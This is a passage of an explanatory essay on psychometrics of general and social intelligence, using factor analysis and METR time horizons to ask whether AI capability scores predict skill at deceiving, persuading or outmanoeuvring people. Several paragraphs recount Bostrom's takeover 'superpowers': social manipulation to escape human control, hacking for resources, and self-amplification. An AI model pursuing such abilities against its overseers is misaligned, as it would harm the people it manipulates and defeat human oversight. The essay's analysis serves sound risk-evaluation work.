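# Human psychometrics of general and social intelligence as an analogy for AI

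## The argument from human intelligence tests to AI

Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities and traits, mostly through tests. Its best-known finding about ability is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests as different as vocabulary, arithmetic and rotating a shape in the mind. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explained it. The general factor, or g, is the statistical dimension that summarises what a set of correlated tests have in common. L. L. Thurstone and others argued instead for a set of distinct abilities, and the data were compatible with both views. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, put the average correlation between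 different abilities at about 0.30 to 0.50, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. Many psychologists adopted a compromise in which abilities form a hierarchy, with g at the top, ten to fifteen broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and single tests at the bottom.

AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems, show a similar pattern: models that do well on one tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It is much less clear whether such a number helps predict how well a system would deceive, persuade, bargain with or outplan a human.

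### The inference in five steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning from people to machines goes as follows.

1. Across people, scores on different mental tests correlate positively.
2. One general factor summarises a large part of what those tests share.
3. Social and strategic abilities share in that factor, so people with high g also tend to be better at reading, persuading and outmanoeuvring others.
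4. Across AI models, benchmark scores correlate positively too, and one factor summarises much of what they share.
5. Therefore a general measure of AI capability, such as the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability), should predict how AI systems fare against human opponents.

Using this evidence to predict how AI systems will perform against opponents requires assuming that social and strategic skill goes together with other abilities in machines as it does in people. The evidence about social ability comes from people, and the benchmarks behind the AI factor consist largely of mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, where nobody is working against the model. The human evidence matters to the extent that data on AI systems facing opponents are scarce, since a researcher with plenty of such data could check the assumption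 directly.

If the added premise is true, trends in general capability, such as progress on software tasks, also indicate how close AI systems are to being able to defeat human opposition. If it is false, a system with a middling general score might be an excellent manipulator, and one that tops every index might bargain badly. Evaluators would then have to test adversarial ability (skill at getting one's way against someone who is trying to prevent it) separately for each new model.

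### Charisma and the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argues that intelligence includes social skill. He and Nate Soares make this case in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on *If Anyone Builds It*, the website for their book on that danger. They answer people who contrast charisma with intelligence: "charisma isn't a substance produced by your kidneys." Charm, like engineering skill, comes from processes in the brain, many of them unconscious. Yudkowsky and Soares use "artificial intelligence" to mean a machine version of everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's power to move a crowd.

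This passage compares species rather than individual people, and it sets aside how charm and intellect are divided between "the nerds and the pop stars." A finding that charm and mathematical skill were unrelated across people would not refute the comparison, and a strong correlation would do little to support it. Applying the comparison to AI is the doubtful step. The human brain also controls balance and appetite, yet a machine could become superb at mathematics without acquiring either. The argument therefore needs empirical evidence that the methods now producing better coders and mathematicians are also producing the full range of abilities, including social ones.

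*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls the view that charisma is a facet of intelligence "standard rationalist doctrine" and mostly agrees with it. "Rationalist" here refers to the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. But the essay distinguishes the power of the human species from the power of one individual inside existing markets and governments. An AI system trying to get its way among people would, at least at first, be in the individual's position, where differences between individuals become relevant again.

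In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between the relevant skills. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the sixth chapter, AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and certain "superpowers" would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world. Strategising would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition, social manipulation would help it win support and escape human control, and hacking would help it obtain hardware and money. The list also includes technology research and the ability to amplify its own intelligence.

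A list of separate skills is compatible with a common factor, since human broad abilities are also separate and still correlate, but it makes it natural to ask how far a given system has got with each skill. Bostrom's chapter also describes how a system strong in AI research might build the social skills it lacked, a route with no obvious counterpart in human testing. If that is possible, a weak correlation between research ability and skill at manipulation in today's models is poor reassurance, because a system good enough at AI research could give itself the skill it lacked.

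Others doubt that ability, however broad, determines who wins. A reader commenting on *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people pursuing complex goals together need physical and social control as well as intelligent planning. Different people supply different parts, and who ends up with power is "the outcome of complex social dynamics". On this view, even a perfect measure of ability would leave much of a contest's outcome unexplained. The commenter also concedes that communities with more "collective intelligence", and the physical opportunities to use it, generally succeed at the expense of others. This concession matters a lot for AI because a developer can run many copies of one model side by side.

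### Correlation, error and validity

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one score falls exactly as the other rises, through 0 to 1. If scores on a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, someone in the top half on vocabulary has about a two in three chance of being in the top half on arithmetic. At 0.3, the chance is about three in five.

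Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. Squaring the correlation (r) between two tests gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variance in one test's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. In the vocabulary example, r² is 0.25, so vocabulary explains 25% of the variance in arithmetic scores. "Explains" does not imply causation here. For example, shoe size explains much of the variance in reading scores among schoolchildren of mixed ages, because older children have bigger feet and more years of reading practice.

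Scores contain noise as well. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that is not measurement error. One way to estimate it is to give the same people the test twice. If a ten-question quiz on reading faces correlates at only 0.5 between Monday's sitting and Tuesday's, its reliability is about 0.5. Noise of this kind hides real relationships, and in 1904 Spearman worked out by how much:

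observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the face quiz has a reliability of 0.5, a vocabulary test has a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between the two abilities is 0.6. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.67, so the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 times 0.67, or about 0.40. Even if the two abilities were identical, the expected correlation would be only 0.67. A low correlation between a social test and an intelligence test can therefore mean that social skill is separate from intelligence, or only that the social test is noisy. Researchers can use the same formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, provided the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If people take both tests on the same bad day, the shared error raises the observed correlation.

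Correcting for noise does not help when a test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A test of social judgement made up of long written scenarios may largely measure reading comprehension, and would then correlate with vocabulary for reasons unrelated to social skill. Even established tests are hard to classify. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people see a photograph of only the area around a person's eyes and choose a description of what it conveys. Bryan and Mayer classed it as a test of emotional intelligence, but granted that there was some case for classing it as a test of personal intelligence (reasoning about personality), because the answers include traits as well as emotions.

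An ability is what someone can do, and a disposition is what they tend to do. A poker player who bluffs well but is honest at home is able to deceive but has little disposition to. Bryan and Mayer excluded questionnaires in which people judge their own emotional intelligence because, unlike ability tests, these have no right or wrong answers. The five-step inference concerns only ability. An AI model might be able to deceive its users but never do so, or it might try often and fail, and we couldn't tell which from a capability score.

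Time horizon and bargaining skill may be only weakly correlated even if each correlates well with a general factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that across AI models the factor correlates at 0.9 with time horizon and at 0.5 with bargaining skill. If the factor is all that time horizon and bargaining skill have in common, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and time horizon explains about 20% of the variance in bargaining skill. Without that assumption, their correlation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

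### The time horizon

The general measure cited most in debates about AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

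METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. A model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls off. The probability is one half when t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

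OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Citing that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is more than three doublings a year, compared with slightly under two in Cotra's account of 2019 to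 2025.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise for the most capable models. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks and put the resulting uncertainty at often a factor of two in both directions. An error of that size has a standard deviation of about half a doubling, and it matters more when the models compared have similar horizons. Reliability would be about 0.98 among models whose true horizons have a standard deviation of four doublings, but about 0.5 among leading models whose true horizons have a standard deviation of only half a doubling. By Spearman's formula, a true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly reliable test of persuasion would be observed as 0.79 in the wide group and 0.57 in the narrow one.

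An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor is harmless for this purpose, because it doesn't change the order of the models or, on a logarithmic scale, the horizons' correlation with any other score. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

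Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

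As for construct validity, METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Results on less tidy work are weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the November update, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of delegated research tasks lasting two to four hours. Taken at face value, that is a horizon of a few hours on real work, well short of a week.

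Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The 80% threshold is harsh for real work, where some tasks may be impossible as set. If 15% were impossible, a system would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach the threshold. Even so, gaps this large suggest that horizon lengths do not carry over from tidy tasks to messy ones, whether or not the ranking of models does.

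Contests with people are even less like fixing software bugs, because a negotiator changes behaviour when the other side gets close to succeeding. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. But human working time may be the wrong scale for contests, because their difficulty depends on the opponent. A five-minute chess game against a grandmaster is harder to win than a five-hour game against a beginner.

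## How a general factor is calculated from test scores

Researchers calculate a general factor entirely from the correlations between test scores, so it depends on both the tests and the people who took them. Unlike a time horizon, which is measured in working time, it has no natural unit.

### From a table of scores to g

The calculation starts from a table with one row per person and one column per test. Raw scores come on different scales (words defined, seconds taken, puzzles solved), so the researcher first standardises each column by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of the scores' spread. Every test then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Next, the researcher correlates each pair of columns and writes the results in a square grid called the correlation matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1 because every test correlates perfectly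 with itself.

Suppose that five tests all correlate with one another at 0.4. The simplest general score is the sum of the five standardised scores, and its variance is the total of all the entries in the matrix: five 1s and twenty 0.4s, which make 13. Five unrelated tests would give only 5. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures the most variance, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1 (without a rule of this kind, larger weights would always give more variance). These five tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√5, and the variance of the component is 13/5 = 2.6. Mathematicians call this number the first eigenvalue of the matrix. For k tests that all correlate at r, where r is above zero:

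first eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1)r

The five tests have a total variance of 5, so the component accounts for 2.6/5, or 52%, of it. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, which here is √0.52 = 0.72.

To score a person, the researcher multiplies each standardised score by its weight and adds the results. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on all five tests scores 1.39 standard deviations above average on the component, or about 121 on an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The combined score is more unusual than any of the five separate scores because few people do well on everything. Someone who is two standard deviations above average on one test and average on the other four gets only about 108.

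The percentage of variance that the first component accounts for depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. With r held at 0.4, it is 70% for two tests, 46% for ten, and close to 40% for a very long battery. Even with five uncorrelated tests, the first component would account for 20%.

### Common factors and the product of loadings

A principal component summarises all the variance in the scores, including measurement error and skills that only one test requires. Common factor analysis tries to separate these from what the tests share. The one-factor model, which dynomight (2021), in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, sets out in a discussion with readers, treats each standardised score as

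score on test i = loading of test i × g + remainder of test i

where g has a variance of 1 and the remainders are unrelated to g and to each other. Since g is then the only thing that two tests share, the expected correlation between them is the product of their loadings, as in the earlier example of time horizon and bargaining skill. In the five-test example every loading must be √0.4 = 0.63, and the factor accounts for the average squared loading, which is 40%. The principal component reached 52% by absorbing variance that belongs to single tests.

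Real batteries show almost exactly this gap. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) assembled small batteries at random from 42 tests taken by 433 adults. On average, the first principal component accounted for 52% of the variance and the common factor for 40%. Psychologists usually put the share at 40 to 60%, so the choice of method alone can change a battery's result by half of that range. Principal components inflate weak loadings the most. A test of immediate visual memory, placed in batteries with four other tests, had an average loading of 0.44 by principal components and 0.32 by common factor analysis.

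Any g score given to a person is an estimate, because the model does not define g as a sum of test scores. Major compared first-component scores from the small batteries with g scores from a hierarchical model of the abilities in the full collection. The correlation was 0.93 for batteries of nine tests, 0.89 for five and 0.81 for three.

### From Spearman to the three-level model

In 1904 Spearman published the data that began research on the general factor. He collected pupils' rankings in four subjects and in music at a boys' preparatory school, and measured how small a difference in pitch they could hear on a single-stringed instrument. The table gives the correlations he observed. Its last column gives each measure's loading in a one-factor analysis, from doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on g.

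| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Music | | | | | | 0.65 |

The product rule reproduces all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06 using only six numbers. For classics and music, it gives 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63. The largest error is for French and pitch, where the rule gives 0.59 and Spearman observed 0.65.

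Spearman tested the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire on pitch, shades of grey and weights. Ratings of the children's intelligence correlated with their sensory scores at 0.38 on average. The ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sensory tests correlated with each other at 0.25. Using these last two figures in place of reliabilities in his correction formula, he estimated a true correlation of about 1. He concluded that what the senses have in common is also what intellectual abilities have in common. A sample of 24 children is weak support for this conclusion, especially since the correction multiplies the observed correlation, and any error in it, by 2.7.

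Spearman also found an exception. What two Latin exercises had in common overlapped only about 74% with what two French exercises had in common, leaving 26% specific to each language. He treated such cases as rare and limited to closely similar activities. Thurstone built his theory around groups of related tests. According to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017), he proposed seven factors and rejected g, but later accepted a general factor above the seven because they correlated with one another.

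In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 460 data sets that arranged mental abilities in three levels: narrow abilities, broad abilities and a general factor. Psychologists later merged his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar abstract problems) from crystallised ability (acquired knowledge and its use). The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is the standard version of the hierarchy. Bryan and Mayer give the example of visual processing, a broad ability that includes narrow abilities such as paper-folding and mental rotation. Many researchers now count emotional intelligence as a broad ability too.

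Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) note in *More Than “Just 1 g”?* that Horn opposed putting a general factor at the top, although Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory bears his name. They also note that in CHC studies, fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, and in some analyses indistinguishable from it, yet the single tests with the highest loadings on g tend to be tests of knowledge such as vocabulary. They attribute this to each fluid test also drawing heavily on skills specific to that test, whose effects cancel out only when researchers combine several such tests.

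### Hierarchical and bifactor models

There are two common ways to combine g with the broad abilities. In a hierarchical model, g affects test scores only through the broad abilities. In a bifactor model, every test has its own direct loading on g and a separate loading on a broad factor, which now stands for whatever related tests share beyond g. Cucina and Byle write the two models as equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

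- Hierarchical: test = c × broad ability + remainder, and broad ability = d × g + remainder
- Bifactor: test = a × g + b × broad factor + remainder

In a hypothetical hierarchical model, verbal ability loads on g at 0.8, and vocabulary and spelling load on verbal ability at 0.9 and 0.6. Vocabulary's loading on g must then be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and spelling's 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Their loadings on the part of verbal ability that is independent of g are 0.54 and 0.36. For both tests, the ratio of the g loading to the independent verbal loading is 4 to 3, and it must be the same for every verbal test in the model. The bifactor model doesn't have this restriction, so vocabulary could depend mostly on g and spelling mostly on a purely verbal skill.

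Cucina and Byle compared the bifactor and hierarchical models 166 times, using 58 data sets with 1.7 million test takers. On one standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the bifactor model did better in 165 comparisons and tied in the other. Its median was 0.92, against 0.85 for the hierarchical model. But the bifactor model is more flexible, and a more flexible model tends to fit better whether or not it is right. Cucina and Byle discuss a simulation by Morgan and colleagues in which the data came from a hierarchical model, yet the fit indices still favoured the bifactor model 64 to 83% of the time. They argue that this bias can't explain a result as lopsided as their own. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, but many of the 166 comparisons re-analyse the same data in slightly different ways, and the simulation left out the small extra links between tests that real batteries contain.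 Murray and Johnson found in another simulation that such links can make the bifactor model fit better even when the hierarchical one is true.

Even a model that fits perfectly would not show what causes the scores to correlate. In the invented example, the hierarchical model predicts a correlation between vocabulary and spelling of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A bifactor model with the loadings just given predicts the same correlation, 0.72 × 0.48 + 0.54 × 0.36 = 0.54, so no amount of test data could distinguish the two models.

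The correlations also don't show what g is. A single property of the brain would produce correlations that follow the product rule, but so could many separate influences that each improve performance on every test. Dynomight looked at physical tests such as grip strength and pull-ups in 283 male college students and found mostly positive correlations and no negative ones. "Fitness" summarises these results well enough, even though no single organ produces it. Sarraf and colleagues distinguish a g that causes test performance from a g that only indexes it, as a price index summarises prices without setting them. Spearman allowed for more than one cause in 1904, when he attributed the correlations to a common "Function (or group of Functions)".

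### Does every battery give the same g?

In 2004, Johnson, Bouchard and three colleagues tested whether g is only a summary of whichever tests a psychologist chooses, in which case different batteries should give different versions of it. They extracted a g from each of three batteries, which psychologists had designed for different purposes, and found that the three versions were completely correlated. The participants came from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. According to Major, who used the same collection of tests, they were twins, their spouses and other relatives. Over six days of assessments, they took 14 tests from the Comprehensive Ability Battery, 17 from an extended Hawaii Battery and the 11 tests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale.

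These correlations are between factors inside a statistical model, which has removed the noise of individual tests. Scores a psychologist could calculate for a person agree less closely, as Major's figures for small batteries show.

Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the exercise in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which had few verbal tests and many of perception and dexterity. The g factors from different batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, except in pairs that included the Cattell Culture Fair Test, a set of four very similar puzzles about completing abstract patterns. Its lowest correlation with another g was 0.77. So g does not depend much on the particular tests in a battery if they are varied and come from the range that psychologists normally use, but a narrow battery can produce a noticeably different g.

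### The law of diminishing returns

Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists use the name Spearman's law of diminishing returns for this pattern, in which g explains less of the variation among high scorers. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* describes one proposed explanation, in which g works like fuel. A shortage of it holds people back on every task, whereas people with plenty differ mainly in their specific abilities.

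*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that indicates the size of the effect. The researchers divided the children by their verbal reasoning scores and analysed seven other tests in each group. The first principal component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. By the eigenvalue formula, these figures correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.34 and 0.26.

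Most of the evidence suggests that test scores depend less on g at higher levels of ability. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that correlations between tests and g loadings both decrease with ability. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. In 26 of their 34 estimates, additional g raised test scores less at the top of the range than at the bottom, though the difference was mostly small. Six estimates showed no clear difference, and two, both from the first weeks of kindergarten, showed the reverse.

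Arden and Plomin were less convinced in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (2007). In British twins aged 7, 9 and 10, the first component was larger in the low-scoring half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant mainly at age 7, chiefly in girls. They had converted each test's scores to a bell curve, which limits the distortion from tests that are too easy or too hard, but each analysis used only three tests.

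Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that the pattern can also arise when illness, low motivation or trouble with the language affects some people's scores more than others'. A child with a fever does badly on every test, which raises the correlations among low scorers without any change in the structure of ability.

I'd be wrong to call the law settled on this evidence, but a small real effect seems likelier than none.

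 If AI models followed the same pattern, a general capability score would be least informative about differences among the strongest ones.

### How the choice of tests shapes the factor

Carroll accepted that the character of a general factor depends on the tests that go into it. Major's results show that this effect can be large in small batteries. Numerical ability had a higher loading when the battery contained two other tests with numbers. The loading of Block Design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks, ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 depending on which two tests accompanied it.

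Large batteries reduce this problem only for the kinds of test they include. The 42 tests in the Minnesota collection cover vocabulary, arithmetic, memory, rotating shapes, finding hidden figures and much else, but none of them puts the test taker against an opponent. The Hawaii Battery originally had a test of social perception, but the Minnesota researchers left it out to avoid overlap with their other tests. The agreement between the three batteries therefore covers only how well people solve problems that don't change while they work on them.

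Analyzing such a battery cannot show whether skill in contests belongs to the same factor. For example, the five tests that correlate at 0.4 have the same correlation matrix whether success at a bluffing game left out of the battery correlates with them at 0 or at 0.6. The first component is therefore also the same, and it still accounts for 52% of the variance.

Adding one contest would help, but the result would still depend on the rest of the battery. Suppose the bluffing game correlates at 0.1 with each of the five tests. Its loading on the first principal component is then 0.22, and a psychologist might well discard it as a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose four more contests, such as bargaining and detecting lies, are then added, and the five contests correlate with each other at 0.4 and with the original tests at 0.1. All ten tests now load on the first component at 0.56, so the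 bluffing game's loading has more than doubled even though the game and people's skill at it are the same. The first component accounts for 31% of the variance, and a second component, which separates contests from solitary problems, accounts for another 21%.

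## Why different mental tests correlate

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the positive correlations among mental tests (the "positive manifold"): one cause that affects every test, overlap between the many small processes that tests draw on, abilities that help each other grow, and a few processes that limit performance on almost every task. Any of the four would produce the correlations, but they lead to different predictions about an ability that the test batteries leave out, such as bluffing.

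### A common cause

The oldest explanation is that people differ in some property of the brain that affects how well they do on every mental task. Spearman called this property mental energy. Later candidates include how quickly or efficiently the brain handles information, brain size, and the capacity of working memory, which holds information in mind during a task. The psychologist Arthur Jensen treated g as a source of differences in performance, not only a summary of them. Under this causal reading of the one-factor equation, if someone's g rose by one standard deviation, their score on each test would rise by that test's loading.

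The best evidence for a common cause is that a test's content seems to matter so little. Vocabulary tests have almost nothing in common with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles about abstract patterns, yet both load highly on g. Different batteries of tests also gave almost the same g.

The main objection is that nobody has found the cause. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues write that there is ample evidence that the usual candidates play a major role in intelligence, but that researchers have not accepted any as the single cause. The known correlations between these candidates and intelligence are modest. Tredoux (2025), in a commentary on the early disputes about g, puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, which is 16% of the variance. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes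 Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) found that people with faster general processing did better on reasoning tests, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.36, or 3 to 13% of the variance.

A defender of a single common cause can reply that it is something broader, such as the brain's overall efficiency, which size and speed each reflect imperfectly. That may be right, but efficiency looks less like one cause the more separate properties it includes.

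### Overlapping samples of small processes

In 1916 the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general cause. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. He deliberately left open what a bond was, so it might be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought.

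Suppose there are N such processes, people's strengths on different processes are unrelated, and each strength has a variance of 1. A person's test score is the sum of their strengths on the processes the test uses. Test 1 uses a random fraction p₁ of the processes, and test 2 uses a random fraction p₂.

1. Test 1 uses p₁N processes. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so its scores have a variance of p₁N. Scores on test 2 have a variance of p₂N.
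2. Each process in test 1 has a chance p₂ of also being in test 2, so the tests share about p₁p₂N processes.
3. Only the shared processes make the two scores rise and fall together. Each adds 1 to the covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by the spread of the scores. The covariance is therefore p₁p₂N.
4. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

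If two tests each use 400 of 1,000 processes, they share about 160, and their correlation is 160/400 = 0.4. Five such tests would have the same correlation matrix as the five tests in the earlier example, but all five would share only about 10 of the 1,000 processes.

The formula is the product rule again, with √p as each test's loading, which is why the two accounts are so hard to tell apart. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and concludes that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply radically different things about how the brain works. The best evidence for sampling is that it fits equally well and needs no undiscovered general cause.

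Tredoux objects that Thomson built g into his assumptions. Tredoux argues that if every process can contribute to any test, each one is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided g into parts. Thomson knew of this objection and replied that he meant much more than that g was composite. He said the causes behind it were "an inextricable tangle".

The disagreement is partly about words, because in Thomson's model a person's total strength over all N processes correlates with each test at exactly √p, and that total could be called g. But the models still differ on whether g is a single property of the brain. In Thomson's model, two people with the same total could be strong on almost entirely different processes, so a search for the brain property they share would fail.

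Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised further empirical problems with sampling theory, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although the theory suggests that only complex tests should. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while scores on some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate highly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest, which is odd if every ability draws on processes from all over the mind.

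Much of the difficulty disappears if the overlap isn't assumed to be random, because tests of similar content could then share more processes, and damage to one cluster of processes could have narrow effects. But if theorists can choose the overlap freely, the theory can fit almost any pattern of positive correlations, and Jensen considered it too vague to refute directly. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the theory has little practical use as long as nobody says what the bonds are.

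### Shalizi's argument that g is a myth

The statistician Cosma Shalizi used Thomson's model to attack g in his widely cited essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He starts by arguing that any set of positively correlated tests must yield a general factor, whatever produced the correlations.

When every correlation between tests is positive, every test has a positive loading on the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardised scores that captures the most variance. To calculate the variance of a weighted sum, multiply weight × weight × correlation for every pair of tests, including each test paired with itself, and add the results. If some weights were negative and others positive, making them all positive would raise this total. The weights that capture the most variance therefore all have the same sign, and the loadings are all positive.

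The factor will usually look substantial too. Shalizi generated random correlation matrices for five imaginary tests, with no underlying causes, and the best single factor described 47% of the variance on average. When he limited every correlation to between 0 and 0.5, the average fell to 29%, a result he thought many researchers would still be happy to publish.

He then built a version of Thomson's model with 2,766 unrelated abilities and 11 tests, the number in one edition of the Wechsler adult scale. Each test used a random number of abilities from a shared pool of 500 and up to 500 more of its own. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests. In scores for 1,000 simulated people, one factor still described 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard statistical test found no sign that more than one factor was necessary. The 48% was higher than the average of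 29% over a thousand repetitions.

Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may happen to show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is. He doesn't claim to have shown that g is unreal.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post replying to Shalizi, accuses him of misstating key facts and leaving out the best evidence for g. His weakest claim is that mental tests correlate positively largely because of how psychologists choose them. He argues that they accept a new test only if it correlates with the old ones, which guarantees a general factor. This may well inflate the factor in modern test batteries, but it cannot explain Spearman's 1904 results, which predate such batteries. Shalizi also complains that researchers rarely test whether a stated factor model fits the data. Cucina and Byle have since done this on a large scale.

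The algebra also takes the positive correlations as given, so it doesn't explain them. Thomson's model is one explanation, but Shalizi concedes that the tests he simulated with it fit a single factor too well, since real batteries such as the Wechsler need several.

In a later notebook entry, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), he agrees that correlations alone will never distinguish the two models and suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If one factor determined everyone's expected scores on ten tests, those scores would lie along a single line in ten-dimensional space, while Thomson's abilities would scatter them in all directions. But in Spearman's theory each test also requires a skill of its own, and these skills would scatter the scores too, so the proposal would need a way to tell the two kinds of scatter apart.

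### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation without a general cause and without shared processes. They compare the mind to a lake, where healthy plants, fish and water support one another, so that a lake in good condition on one measure tends to be in good condition on the rest. In the same way, better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, and describe the growth of each ability by

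dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over every other ability j, and

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing
- aᵢ is its growth rate
- Kᵢ is the limit set by its own resources, such as the size of the relevant neural system
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i

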